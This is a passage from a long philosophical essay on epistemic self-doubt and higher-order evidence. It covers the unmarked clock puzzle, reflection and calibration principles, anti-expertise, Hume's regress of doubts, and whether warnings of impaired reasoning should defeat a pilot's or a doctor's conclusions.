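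Christensen then presents a version of the clock in which confidence fades gradually with distance. Chloe is looking at the minute hand, which is at 21. Her rational credence is 0.3 in 21, 0.2 in each of 20 and 22, and 0.1 in each of 19 and 23, with the remainder spread further out. Someone she trusts gives her a chart of the credences that are rational for her at every position of the hand. According to the chart, her credence in 21 should be 0.3 if the hand is at 21 and lower if it is anywhere else. Chloe thinks the hand is probably somewhere else, so she should think that 0.3 is probably too high and certainly not too low. This seems to put her in Brayden's position. But if she lowers her credence, it no longer matches the one the chart gives for the hand's actual position.

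Rational Reflection conflicts with the chart. The principle requires Chloe's credence in 21 to be 0.3 on the supposition that 0.3 is the rational credence in 21. But on that same supposition, the chart implies that the hand is at 21, so her credence has to be 1. Christensen considers giving up the principle, denying that the chart is right, and holding that the chart is right only for people who don't know what it contains.

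The philosopher Adam Elga showed in 2013 that the problem extends beyond clocks. Let P′ be a complete set of credences that an agent thinks might be ideal. Rational Reflection requires the agent to adopt P′ on the supposition that P′ is ideal. On that supposition, the agent must be certain that P′ is ideal, so P′ must itself include that certainty. The same holds for every other candidate, so the principle rules out any rational uncertainty about which credences are rational.

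Elga's repair, New Rational Reflection, is

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H | P′ is ideal).

*Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Dorst 2018) explains the reasoning behind it. An agent that learns which credences its evidence supports has gained new information, and it should respond to that information as the ideal credences would require. This solves Chloe's problem, because on the supposition that the credences for position 21 are ideal, both sides of the equation give 21 a probability of 1.

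Lasonen-Aarnio (2015), in *New Rational Reflection and Internalism about Rationality*, argues that an intuitive way of motivating the new principle fails and that the principle has counterexamples. At the very least, she says, it puts controversial limits on the situations an agent can be in. Suppose that a needle is equally likely to be low, in the middle or high. When it is low, an observer can see that it isn't high, but when it is in the middle or high, glare stops her from ruling anything out. Now say the needle is low, and the observer supposes that the ideal credences are one third for each position. Those credences would be ideal only if the needle were in the middle or high. She has already ruled out high, so on this supposition she should be certain that it is in the middle. New Rational Reflection requires her to be only 50% confident of that, because someone who started with equal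 credences in all three positions and then ruled out high would be 50% confident. A defender of the principle has to say that nobody could have evidence like hers.

Lasonen-Aarnio objects more generally that such principles accommodate some kinds of uncertainty about rationality but not others. For instance, an agent might reasonably doubt whether rationality requires New Rational Reflection, and it isn't clear how the principle could accommodate that doubt.

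New Rational Reflection also doesn't help the observer who loses every bet on parity, because she already satisfies it. Everyone who supposes that the credences centred on 20 are ideal agrees that the hand is at 20, but that agreement doesn't limit how misleading the observer's credences can be before she makes that supposition. In a draft of *Evidence*, Dorst (2016) calls the old principle too strong and the new one too weak.

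### When evidence remains a good guide

Dorst's framework for comparing such principles starts from a set of possible states of the world. Each state settles ordinary facts, such as whether it is raining, and also which credences the agent ought to have. "I should be 70% confident of rain" is then true in some states and false in others, so an agent can have a credence in it just as it can in rain. An agent has higher-order uncertainty when it is unsure which credences it ought to have.

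In one of Dorst's examples, an author is confident of his paper's thesis but remembers that his past arguments often turned out worse than he had thought. On their own, his arguments warrant 80% confidence in the thesis if they are good and 40% if they are bad, but he can't fully tell which they are. Suppose he should be 75% sure that they are good if they are, and 50% sure that they are good if they are bad. His credence in the thesis should then be 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70% if the arguments are good, and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% if they are bad. Even if the right credence is 70%, he should leave open that it is 60%, because he can't be sure that his arguments are good.

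If he found out that the right credence had been 60%, he should drop to 40%, because he would have learned that his arguments were bad. Rational Reflection would have him settle on 60%. But if he found out that it had been at least 70%, he should become more confident, not less. Dorst, in the later version of *Evidence*, builds a principle called Trust on this asymmetry. In its simplest form it requires

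P(H | Pr(H) ≥ x) ≥ x,

and in full it requires the same after the agent has taken in any further information. The idea is that if rational credences go up and down with the truth, then learning that the rational credence in H is above some threshold can't count against H.

Trust permits a lot of self-doubt, but it limits how far an agent's credences can differ from its opinions about what they should be. If an agent should be 90% confident that its credence in H should be at least 90%, then its credence in H should be at least 81%. If its credence in H should be 10%, then it should be at most 50% confident that this credence should be 20% or more. Dorst argues that an agent should always prefer to use free evidence if and only if Trust holds. In 2021 he and four colleagues extended the approach to experts in general. On their account, deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision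 with the expert's opinions instead of one's own.

Trust fails badly on the clock. When the hand is at 20, the rational credence in "odd" is 2/3. But the rational credence in "odd" is at least 2/3 only at even positions, so supposing that the rational credence is that high, the observer should be certain that the position is not odd. Trust also implies positive access, the principle that if an agent should be certain of something, it should be certain that it should be certain of it. At 20 the observer should be certain that the hand is between 19 and 21, but she can't be certain that she should be. Anyone who thinks all rational agents satisfy Trust must therefore reject Williamson's description of the clock. *Updating for Externalists*, by J. Dmitri Gallow, sets out the reverse argument, which uses the clock against positive access.

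If the description is correct, an agent may need a different way of updating. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2017 that an agent that can be unsure of its evidence can expect to be more accurate if it updates on the fact that it has learned a proposition than if it does Bayesian updating on the proposition itself. On the clock, "The hand is at 19, 20 or 21" leaves three possibilities, but "I have learned exactly that the hand is at 19, 20 or 21" is true only when the hand is at 20. An observer who followed this policy would always know the exact position, but following it seems to require eyesight she lacks. Gallow also thinks such agents should give up ordinary updating, and he recommends that they adopt the learning dispositions they can expect to make them most accurate.

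### Whether a rational agent can always tell

Williamson's observer seems to need the same impossible eyesight. To follow her evidence perfectly, she has to shift her credences by one position whenever the hand moves by one. The middle of the three positions she leaves open is then always the true one, so she could work out the hand's position if she could inspect her credences. The puzzle remains only if she also can't tell her credences apart. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent can't usefully correct itself without a fairly accurate idea of what it believes.

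Internalists hold that rational agents can always tell what their evidence is, or at least what it requires of them. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* defends a related view, on which reading the clock is an ordinary measurement, the observer's best guess at the position is the result, and an ideal observer's mistakes are random. Suppose that when the hand is at n, the observer gets an impression of n − 1, n or n + 1, each equally often, and that she knows which impression she has. If her impression is 20, she gives a credence of one third to each of 19, 20 and 21, as before. She bets on "odd" and wins whenever the hand is not at 20, which is two times out of three.

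| Observer | Credence in the parity she favours | How often she is right | Result of 60 even bets of $1 | Brier score for parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 50% | 50% | $0 on average | 0.25 |
| Has a range centred on the hand | 67% | 0% | −$60 | 0.44 |
| Has a range centred on a noisy impression | 67% | 67% | +$20 on average | 0.22 |

The observer with the noisy impression is calibrated about parity, benefits from looking, and satisfies Rational Reflection, since she knows which credences are rational for her. Although her eyesight is no better than before, her errors are now random and she knows which impression she is working from. These are the only changes.

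Williamson would question whether an observer can always know how things look to her. He notes that two positions may look different to her in ways she can't discriminate. If she can't tell an impression of 20 from an impression of 21, the same puzzle arises for impressions. Internalists also can't settle the matter by calling Williamson's observer incoherent, because such charges often assume that one can always tell what state one is in, as Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio point out in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*.

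The measurement view still seems the better guide to how an actual observer should bet. The total loss occurs only if her credences follow the hand without error, but the credences of someone with imperfect eyesight would almost certainly vary somewhat at random. With the variation assumed in the table, she would win two thirds of her bets whether or not she could identify her impressions. But this doesn't show that rational agents can always tell what their evidence supports.

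Dorst argues, mainly from disagreement, that an agent can't always be certain what its evidence supports. Suppose you and an equally competent colleague look at the same two spoons, and you are more confident than she is that the top one is longer. If you were certain how much confidence the evidence warranted, you could ignore her doubts, because they would only mean that she had misjudged it. But most people think you should become less confident. If they are right, you must have been unsure what the evidence supported.

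An internalist can reply that "should" has two meanings. You may be unsure what an ideal reasoner would think about the spoons. But someone with your limitations should adopt your best estimate of the ideal reasoner's credence, and you can be certain what that estimate is. Dorst answers that the relevant estimate is the one you ought to have, not just the one you happen to have. To know what it is, you would have to know how much to allow for your limitations, and people often get that wrong too.

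## Can an agent doubt its own reliability without contradiction or endless regress?

An agent can't allow for its limitations unless it can admit them, and probability theory seems to make even that difficult. Suppose an accountant is more than 99% sure that a company made a profit last year. She knows she makes mistakes, so she would also like to say that there is more than a 5% chance that she is badly wrong about it. She can't hold both views if her credences are coherent and she knows what they are.

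Here q stands for the claim that the company made a profit. An agent is badly wrong about q if it is over 99% sure of q when q is false, or less than 1% sure of q when q is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the contradiction as follows.

1. The accountant knows her own credence, so she is certain that she is over 99% sure of q.
2. She is therefore certain that she is not less than 1% sure of q, which leaves only one way to be badly wrong: q is false.
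3. So if she gives more than 5% to being badly wrong, she must give more than 5% to q being false.
4. By coherence, her credence in q is then below 95%. But it is above 99%.

Slight uncertainty about her own credences barely helps. Since she gives less than 1% probability to q being false, she could reach 5% only by also giving more than 4% probability to the possibility that she is really less than 1% sure of q.

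She can still admit to mistakes in general. If she holds 1,000 claims with 99.5% confidence each, coherence requires her to expect about five of them to be false, so she can't expect fifty. A coherent agent that knows its credences always expects to be calibrated. The statistician Philip Dawid proved a stronger form of this result in 1982.

### Believing oneself to be an anti-expert

In the 1980s, the philosopher Roy Sorensen studied an extreme form of the problem, in which you take yourself to be an anti-expert about a claim. An anti-expert either believes the claim when it is false or fails to believe it when it is true. You can easily think this of somebody else. But if you believe a claim, know that you believe it, and take yourself to be an anti-expert about it, you have to conclude that the claim is false, which contradicts your belief.

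In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) prove limits on how mistaken an agent can reasonably take itself to be. The Brier score gives a simple limit of this kind. An agent with credence p in a claim expects a score of p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25, so it can never expect to do worse than someone who answers 50% to everything.

Egan and Elga also distinguish unreliable faculties, which don't track the truth well, from anti-reliable ones, which tend to get things wrong. On yes-or-no questions, answers from someone who is right half the time are useless. Someone who is right 10% of the time is as useful as someone who is right 90% of the time, if you know to reverse the less accurate person's answers.

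Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, recounts Egan and Elga's example of a geologist, Professor X, who studies the record of a Professor Z and concludes that Z is an anti-expert about geology, meaning that Z's beliefs about it are highly inaccurate. Then she discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga say she should change her opinions about geology until she is no longer an anti-expert. She ends up believing only that she used to be one.

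In the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, Roush objects that this leaves the geologist without a reason to change her mind. If she thinks only her past self was unreliable, she has no reason to doubt her present opinions, and if she thinks her present self is unreliable, she is incoherent. Roush makes a similar complaint about another of their examples, in which a teacher with a failing memory believes a student is called Sarah and then overhears someone call her Kate. If this is 20 times as likely when her name isn't Sarah, a teacher who was 99% confident that it is Sarah would fall to 83%, while one who had already allowed for his memory and started at 90% would fall to 31%. The calculation shows how he should respond to the overheard name, but not why news about his memory should have lowered his confidence from 99% to 90%.

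Other philosophers think that an agent should sometimes accept that it is an anti-expert about a claim, meaning that it will believe the claim if and only if the claim is false. Changing its mind doesn't help such an agent, and some argue that the evidence of its anti-expertise could be strong enough to accept even if doing so makes its beliefs incoherent. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people are sometimes more rational for believing that they are anti-experts. That is compatible with the proofs, since real people are neither fully coherent nor fully aware of what they believe.

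### Whether an agent must endorse its own credences

Behind these puzzles is the idea that an agent can't regard its own present credences as too high or too low. Christensen calls this principle Self-Respect, and others call it Synchronic Reflection:

P(q | P(q) = x) = x.

An agent's credence in q should be x on the supposition that its credence in q is x. This principle resembles Rational Reflection, except that the agent defers to its actual credence instead of the ideally rational one. Bas van Fraassen proposed a version about future credences in 1984. That version has clear exceptions. If you expect a drug to make you believe tomorrow that you can fly, you shouldn't trust that belief now. But van Fraassen thought the principle about present credences was uncontroversial.

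Suppose a coherent agent has perfect knowledge of its own credences, and its credence in q is x. Its credence in q on the supposition that its credence is x must then also be x, because supposing something it is already certain of changes nothing.

Christensen nevertheless offers a counterexample. Far more people believe to some degree that they are the Messiah than are the Messiah. If reputable psychologists told him that he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 in being the Messiah, which most people sincerely deny having, he should take this seriously. But supposing that he and millions of others do have that credence, his probability of being the Messiah is surely less than one in a million, so he should violate the principle.

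Christensen argues that even an ideal agent with flawless introspection could be in this position, because it would need evidence that its introspection was flawless, and no evidence could justify complete certainty about that. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that being wrong about one's own beliefs is a lack of knowledge, not a failure of rationality. She treats a degree of belief as a disposition to act, so a manager who sincerely denies having racist beliefs may still reveal them in hiring decisions.

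A bookmaker can also exploit anyone who violates Self-Respect. Suppose that your credence in q would be 0.1 on the supposition that it is 0.5, and that you give a small probability n to its being 0.5. The bookmaker offers you three bets:

- You win £(1 − n) if your credence in q is 0.5 and lose £n if it isn't.
- If your credence is 0.5, you lose £9 if q is true and win £1 if it is false. Otherwise the bet is off.
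- If your credence is 0.5, the bookmaker also offers an even bet of £5 that q is true.

You consider each of these bets fair when the bookmaker offers it. If your credence is 0.5, you lose £(3 + n) in total whether or not q is true. If your credence isn't 0.5, you lose £n. Christensen thinks this proves little. When your credence isn't 0.5, you have made only the first two bets, and they would have paid you if your credence had been 0.5 and q had been false. The bookmaker can be sure of winning only because he knows your credence and you don't, and anyone can lose money to someone who knows more about the subject of the bet.

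A weaker version of Self-Respect survives. Suppose Christensen is planning a walk in London and suspects that he is too optimistic about the weather. Conditional on his credence in sunshine being 0.8, he thinks the probability of sunshine is 0.6. He is 90% sure that his credence is 0.8, and he is right. Coherence requires his credence to be between 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64, so his credence of 0.8 is incoherent. An agent that knows its credences fairly well therefore has to come close to endorsing them. Christensen adds that this has little to do with self-regard, because the same arithmetic would prevent him from dismissing his wife's credences as too optimistic if they matched his own and he knew them well.

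### Recalibration

An agent that distrusts its own credence therefore has to change it. To find out by how much, Roush describes its reliability with a separate function, PR, for objective probability, as opposed to credence. In this notation, the agent's calibration curve is

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y.

Coherence doesn't require a person's credences to match objective probabilities. A witness can therefore be 95% sure that the murderer is number 3 in a line-up, be almost certain that she is 95% sure, and still think that she is right only 70% of the time when she is that confident. Roush points out that these beliefs are coherent as long as she is slightly uncertain about either her credence or how often she is right at that level of confidence.

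The witness does violate the Principal Principle, which the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1980. It requires credences to match what one takes the objective probabilities to be, so that someone who knows that a coin is fair should be 50% confident of heads. To apply it, the witness would like to reason that her credence is 95%, that the objective probability of q is 70% when her credence is 95%, and that the objective probability of q is therefore 70%. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* point out, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the curve gives only a probability conditional on her having that credence. A variant of the principle covers conditional probabilities directly. For any condition B,

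P(q | B and PR(q | B) = y) = y.

Taking B to be "P(q) = x" and updating in the ordinary way on both claims gives Roush's re-calibration equation:

P_new(q) = P_old(q | P_old(q) = x and PR(q | P_old(q) = x) = y) = y.

In other words, the agent finds its present credence on the curve and moves to the value the curve gives.

If the witness were certain of her curve, she would lower her confidence from 95% to 70%. Suppose instead that she thinks there is an 80% chance that her true reliability is 70% and a 20% chance that she is an unusually good witness whose reliability is 95%. Her confidence should then be the weighted average, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 75%.

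The correction can also raise confidence, as it should for someone who learns that she is systematically underconfident. The agent's original evidence still counts because it determines where on the curve the agent starts. However, philosophers dispute whether warnings about its own reliability should sometimes make an agent set that evidence aside.

An agent often knows that it may be unreliable but not in which direction it errs. Roush describes a pilot who is 99% sure that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. She then notices that she is at 10,500 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair people's judgment without their noticing. Suppose that half of the people at that height are affected. Roush assumes that if the pilot is affected, the true probability that she has enough fuel could be anything from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. Her new credence should be 0.5 × 99%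 + 0.5 × 50% = 74.5%. A pilot who started at 70% would drop to 60%, and one who started at 50% would stay there.

The average of 0.5 is the weakest part of the calculation. When a friend says that each person's share of a restaurant bill is $500, Roush gives the friend's answer almost no weight, because shares that large are so improbable to begin with. When a judgment is unreliable, an agent should return to the probability it would have assigned without that judgment, which is only sometimes 50%.

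Recalibration also has a more general limit. It could correct the overconfidence of Cara, the radiologist, but it could not give her Dan's sense of which answers were likely to be wrong.

Under Roush's equation, an agent can't go on doubting a credence while keeping it. Once the witness accepts the equation, she can't stay at 95%, just as Christensen can't stay at 0.8 about the weather. The accountant also can't be 99% sure of a profit while thinking there is more than a 5% chance that she is wrong. If she has good evidence that she is wrong that often, she has to resolve the contradiction by lowering her confidence, and she can then admit the risk of error coherently.

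This also seems to answer much of Roush's objection to Egan and Elga. The geologist's past opinions are like readings from an instrument with a known fault. Together with her track record, they are evidence about geology and give her a reason to change her mind, even if she attributes the fault only to her past self.

### Correcting the correction

After lowering her confidence to 75%, the witness might look up how often witnesses who are 75% sure are right. If the answer is 60%, she might lower her confidence to 60% and look that up too, and she might never stop.

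She shouldn't take even the first of these further steps. The 60% figure is for witnesses whose memories alone made them 75% sure. Her memory alone made her 95% sure, and she lowered that to 75% to allow for the unreliability of witnesses. Applying the curve again would count that unreliability twice. The pilot would make the same mistake if she applied the 50% risk of impairment repeatedly. Her confidence would fall from 74.5% to 62%, then 56%, and eventually almost to 50%.

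A second correction makes sense only if she has evidence about how accurate corrected judgments are. If witnesses who had lowered their confidence to 75% in this way were right 65% of the time, she should lower hers to 65%. Without such evidence, 75% is already her best estimate of the objective probability.

### Hume's regress of doubts

David Hume argued in 1739 that an agent can't stop there, because the correction also comes from a fallible mind. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, he starts with mathematics. Its rules are infallible, but people make mistakes in applying them, so even a mathematician should treat a new proof as only probably correct. The same goes for short sums, since a long sum is a series of short ones and would be certain if each of them were. (Standard probability theory gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1, so Hume's point applies to agents that have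 to work out the answer.) *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* (2018) illustrates this with a quadratic equation. If a lot of money depended on the solution and you could buy insurance against a mistake, you would have a practical reason to estimate how often you get such equations wrong.

Hume then applies the same reasoning to that estimate. It might also be wrong, and this further doubt "must weaken still further our first evidence", he says. The judgment behind that doubt might be wrong too, and so on without end, until no confidence remains. For example, if each check leaves 90% of the previous confidence, ten checks leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and fifty leave about 0.5%.

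Hume didn't think anyone could be this sceptical. He argued that after one or two rounds of reflection the mind becomes strained and its ideas grow faint, so further doubts have little effect. He concluded that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought. He also rejected the quick reply that an argument against reason refutes itself by relying on reason. He thought the sceptical argument and the authority of reason would weaken each other step by step until both were gone. If he is right, an agent that never tired of reflecting would have nothing to protect its beliefs from these doubts.

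*Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called this argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". The arithmetic does go wrong in several places. An endless series of reductions need not end at zero. If the first check removes 10% of one's confidence, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, confidence never falls below 81%. Multiplying also assumes that a conclusion is false whenever the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. And the argument can't take the credence in every claim to zero, because the credences in a claim and its negation have to add up to 1. In a more charitable version, each check would introduce a 10% risk that one's judgment is worthless, in which case one's confidence on a yes-or-no question should be 50%. Someone who started out certain would then be at 67% after ten checks, and would approach 50% with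 further checks.

The standard reply is that even this decline need not happen, because an estimate of one's own reliability can be too low as well as too high. The witness gave 80% to the pessimistic view of her reliability and 20% to the optimistic one, but she may doubt those weights. If they should be 90% and 10%, her credence in q should be 72.5%. If they should be 70% and 30%, it should be 77.5%. If she thinks these equally likely, the average is still 75%. However many further levels of doubt she adds, her credence stays at 75% as long as the possible errors balance.

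Hume argued that each check of one's own reliability should lower one's confidence, until none is left. A coherent agent can't expect this steady decline, because its current credence must equal the probability-weighted average of the credences it might have after the next check. If the agent could foresee that the check would lower its confidence, it should already be less confident.

Many recent defenders of Hume reject the standard reply, according to *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*. The paper favours a more basic objection, that reason doesn't oblige anyone to keep repeating the check. Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, say that it takes close attention to detail to tell whether there is a sceptical problem here at all.

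The reply seems sound as far as it goes, but at least the opening step of Hume's argument still stands. If someone starts out certain, the possibility of error can only lower their confidence, because it has no room to rise. Someone at 99% is in nearly the same position, which is why the pilot's doubts lowered her confidence so much more than they would have if she had started at 60%.

The agent also relies on its own judgment to do the averaging. If vanity leads the witness to assign a 20% chance to being unusually reliable, it will probably also affect her judgment of whether 20% is fair. More reflection will then leave her at 75% without making 75% correct, just as taking more readings from a stuck sensor doesn't make the measurement more accurate. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who otherwise criticized Hume's argument harshly, agreed with him that reason can't be defended by reason.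 Hume's own examples of people who do gain confidence are more practical. His mathematician becomes surer of a proof when his friends approve it, and his merchants rely on the way they lay out their accounts, which makes the total more trustworthy than the accountant's skill alone could.

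## Should a warning about its reasoning make an agent give up its conclusion?

A pilot flying alone has no one to confirm her calculations. If she was 99% sure she had enough fuel and is then warned that her altitude may have impaired her reasoning, by Roush's equation she should lower her confidence to about 75%. This assumes that she should heed the warning, which many philosophers dispute when her reasoning was sound.

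The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes such a case. Aisha is flying a small, unpressurized plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps make one answer 99% probable, but she has to calculate which. She concludes that she has enough. Then, like Roush's pilot, she notices her altitude and realizes that she may have hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen). Pilots who do such calculations at that height get the right answer only half the time. Suppose that the air hasn't affected Aisha and that her calculations are correct.

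Her altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank, so the gauges and maps seem to support "yes" as strongly as before. Yet it would be reckless for her to head out over the Pacific.

### Three answers

Many philosophers think the warning defeats Aisha's belief, meaning she is no longer justified in holding it. Richard Feldman argued in 2005 that nobody can reasonably believe "I have enough fuel, but my evidence doesn't support that", because if the second half is true, it is unreasonable to believe the first. Aisha can no longer be confident that her evidence supports "yes", so she should become less confident of "yes". Christensen points out that if her belief were still reasonable, it would be hard to explain why she shouldn't set off with a plane full of passengers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horowitz asks how Aisha could explain reaching a true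 conclusion that her evidence didn't support. She would have to say she got lucky. If she thought hypoxia had led her to that conclusion, she would have to be glad of it, because with a clear head she would have followed her evidence to the wrong answer.

This kind of defeat is puzzling, though, because Aisha's gauges are still good evidence of how much fuel she has, whereas a cloth's appearance under a red lamp is not good evidence of its colour. Lasonen-Aarnio developed the problem in 2014. If the readings logically guarantee that there is enough fuel, they still do after Aisha looks at her altimeter. So if rationality requires people to believe what their evidence guarantees, Aisha would violate that requirement by heeding the warning. One could add an exception for warnings, but another misleading warning could make her doubt whether she had applied the exception correctly. Either the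 exceptions never end or some rule is immune to warnings. If one rule can be immune, it isn't clear why the original rule couldn't be.

Christensen thinks that Aisha will violate some requirement whatever she does, but that lowering her confidence is the best she can do. González de Prado, in *Dispossessing Defeat*, denies that she has to violate anything. In his example, Jane correctly works out that she owes a friend $55, then learns that she has taken a pill that has very probably made her arithmetic unreliable. Her premises still entail the answer, but she can no longer competently rely on them. He concludes that they are no longer reasons she has, just as a fact she had no way of knowing wouldn't be. She therefore responds properly to all the reasons she has if she suspends judgment. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies directly to Lasonen-Aarnio and criticizes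 one argument against defeat for relying on an assumption he considers unjustifiable.

The principle that warnings defeat beliefs can also seem to undermine itself. Someone who accepts it may meet equally competent philosophers who reject it, and their disagreement is a warning about her own reasoning. If she heeds that warning, she has to doubt the principle that was her reason for heeding it. Elga exempts the principle from such doubts. Christensen says the principle can apply even to someone who has good reason to doubt it.

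Michael Titelbaum defends the second position, that sound reasoning entitles Aisha to keep her conclusion. Like Feldman, he assumes that it is never rational to be akratic, which means believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it. Suppose rationality requires Aisha to believe "yes", but a misleading warning could make it rational for her to think she shouldn't. If she thought that and still believed "yes", she would be akratic, and if she didn't believe "yes", she would violate the requirement. One can avoid this conflict by denying that the warning could ever make it rational for her to misjudge her evidence. In Titelbaum's words, "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". He allows that people can be unsure what situation they are in, but not that they can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires of them in it.

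The main objection is that this is dogmatic. Aisha would be as confident in a calculation done at an altitude where half of all such calculations go wrong as in one done on the ground. A pilot whose calculation was wrong would feel just as entitled to her answer. Declan Smithies agrees that an ideally rational person would never be wrong about what her evidence supports. But real people can't track their evidence that closely, and he thinks the best someone like Aisha can do is be akratic.

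Allen Coates, Brian Weatherson and Lasonen-Aarnio defend akrasia more directly. On their view, known as level-splitting, Aisha's belief about the fuel should follow her gauges and maps, while her belief about her own reasoning should take account of her altitude. She should be confident that she has enough fuel and also think that her evidence may well not support this. These beliefs are about different things, and holding both lets her use all her evidence. Similarly, in ethics it isn't odd to say that Sally ought to do something but ought to believe she has most reason not to do it. Coates and Weatherson also argue that a requirement doesn't stop applying just because someone has evidence that she has failed to meet it.

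Horowitz's exception for the dart thrower doesn't cover Aisha, who has no reason to expect her gauges to mislead her. If she thinks they don't support "yes", she should expect the answer to be no.

### Bootstrapping and Independence

Sliwa and Horowitz point out in *Respecting All The Evidence* that akrasia also leads to trouble when the same situation arises repeatedly. Suppose that Aisha does ten such calculations during her flight, gets them all right and keeps every conclusion. Given the warning, she expected to get about five right. But since she believes all ten conclusions, she can infer that she got all ten right. A pilot who is right half the time would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing that well. Aisha therefore decides that the thin air can't have affected her.

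Aisha reaches this verdict without independently checking any of her answers. Philosophers call such reasoning bootstrapping, because it uses a method's own results to show that the method is reliable. If she may keep her belief after one warning, it is hard to see what would stop her from reasoning this way after ten.

Christensen's principle of Independence says that when someone evaluates a challenge to one of her beliefs, she must not rely on the reasoning behind that belief. Under this principle, Aisha may use her altitude or the reading from an oxygen sensor on her finger to decide whether she has hypoxia, but she may not argue that she must be thinking clearly because the answer is yes and she said yes.

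Thomas Kelly objects that it is irrational to ignore good evidence. He adds that Independence makes rationality too easy. Someone could get a calculation completely wrong, lower her confidence after a warning, and then count as rational despite her earlier mistakes, because she now has to set the original evidence aside. Christensen replies that she has responded correctly to the warning but not to everything else, so she is still less rational than someone who got every step right.

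It is also hard to say exactly what one has to set aside. Details of Aisha's calculation can affect how far she should trust it, since it may involve converting gallons to litres, which she often gets wrong even on the ground. Independence could also lead to scepticism if it required people to give up every belief that they have no independent reason to trust. Someone who had to set aside all her moral beliefs at once would have little left with which to judge whether they were reliable. Christensen and Katia Vavova therefore distinguish this requirement from a weaker one, on which people have to revise a belief only if they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Aisha's altitude gives her such a reason, but the mere possibility that her mind is faulty doesn't.

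The weaker requirement still leaves it unclear what an agent should do if the doubt covers all of its reasoning, including the reasoning it would use to respond to the doubt. Sliwa and Horowitz leave this open as a problem for every view on which an agent should take warnings seriously.

### How much confidence should remain

Even if Aisha sets her calculation aside, she still has to decide how confident to be. Roger White discussed a simple rule in 2009, without fully endorsing it. If you draw a conclusion from some evidence, your credence in it should equal your expected reliability, which is how likely you thought, before considering the evidence, that you would get such a question right. If you aren't sure how reliable you are, you use a weighted average, as the witness did. This rule is close to Roush's equation, except that it starts from the agent's conclusion instead of the agent's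 confidence. White's rule gives Aisha a credence of 50%. It also prevents bootstrapping, because after ten calculations she would still expect to have got only five right.

Sliwa and Horowitz call this rule Guess Calibration and argue that it ignores something important. In their example, two doctors, Anton and Anna, must choose between two doses of a painkiller, A and B. They have the same medical evidence, which settles the question if evaluated correctly. Anton correctly concludes that the right dose is B, while Anna mistakenly concludes that it is A. The hospital's chef then confesses to each of them that he put mind-altering mushrooms in their food, and says that doctors in their condition choose the right dose only 60% of the time. He is mistaken, and the mushrooms were ordinary porcini, but neither doctor has reason to suspect that.

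According to White's rule, Anton should be 60% confident in B, Anna should be 60% confident in A, and both are then fully rational. Yet Anna misjudged the evidence and Anton didn't. The rule has the same problem even when there is no warning. Suppose someone with a perfect record has evidence that supports a claim to degree 80%, but she misreads it and becomes 80% confident that the claim is false. Because her expected reliability was 80%, her confidence is rational under White's rule.

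Sliwa and Horowitz propose a different rule, Evidential Calibration. When the evidence favours a claim over its negation, an agent's credence in the claim should equal the expected reliability of the agent's educated guess that it is true. The evidence then determines which dose the doctors should favour, and the chef's warning determines how confident they should be in it. Under this rule, both doctors should be 60% confident in B.

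As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Anna can't follow the new rule. She has been warned that she may be wrong, but she still thinks the evidence favours A, so she has no way to know that she should be 60% confident in B. And if doctors could follow the rule every time, they would always lean towards the right dose, so 60% would be much too low.

Another objection is that the rule ignores how strong the evidence is, since it sets Anton's credence in B at 60% whether the evidence supports B to degree 70% or 99%. Sliwa and Horowitz reply that if stronger evidence reduced the effect of a warning, warnings would have little effect in mathematics, where proofs support their conclusions as strongly as possible. But mathematicians who have reason to think their judgment is impaired should doubt their results like anyone else.

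Evidential Calibration doesn't fully eliminate akrasia either. Anton knows that his credence in B should be 60% if the evidence favours B and 40% if it favours A. If he is 60% sure that it favours B, he should expect the rational credence to be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%. He should therefore think that his credence of 60% might be too high but can't be too low, much like Chloe in front of her clock. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this mismatch because it doesn't lead to bootstrapping.

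The two rules seem to serve different purposes. Evidential Calibration describes someone who has handled both the medical evidence and the warning perfectly. White's rule is the one a doctor can apply, since she knows which conclusion she drew. If 1,000 doctors were right 60% of the time, those who followed White's rule would be calibrated about their own answers, although none would know whether she was one of the 400 who were wrong.

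Miriam Schoenfield makes a similar distinction between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make. Someone who has to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late would do best to follow the plan "leave at 10:30". But she should plan to leave at 10, because she knows she won't follow the plan exactly. Likewise, believing what the evidence supports would be the best plan for Aisha to follow, but if she might have hypoxia, it may not be the best one for her to make.

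### Heeding warnings as a policy

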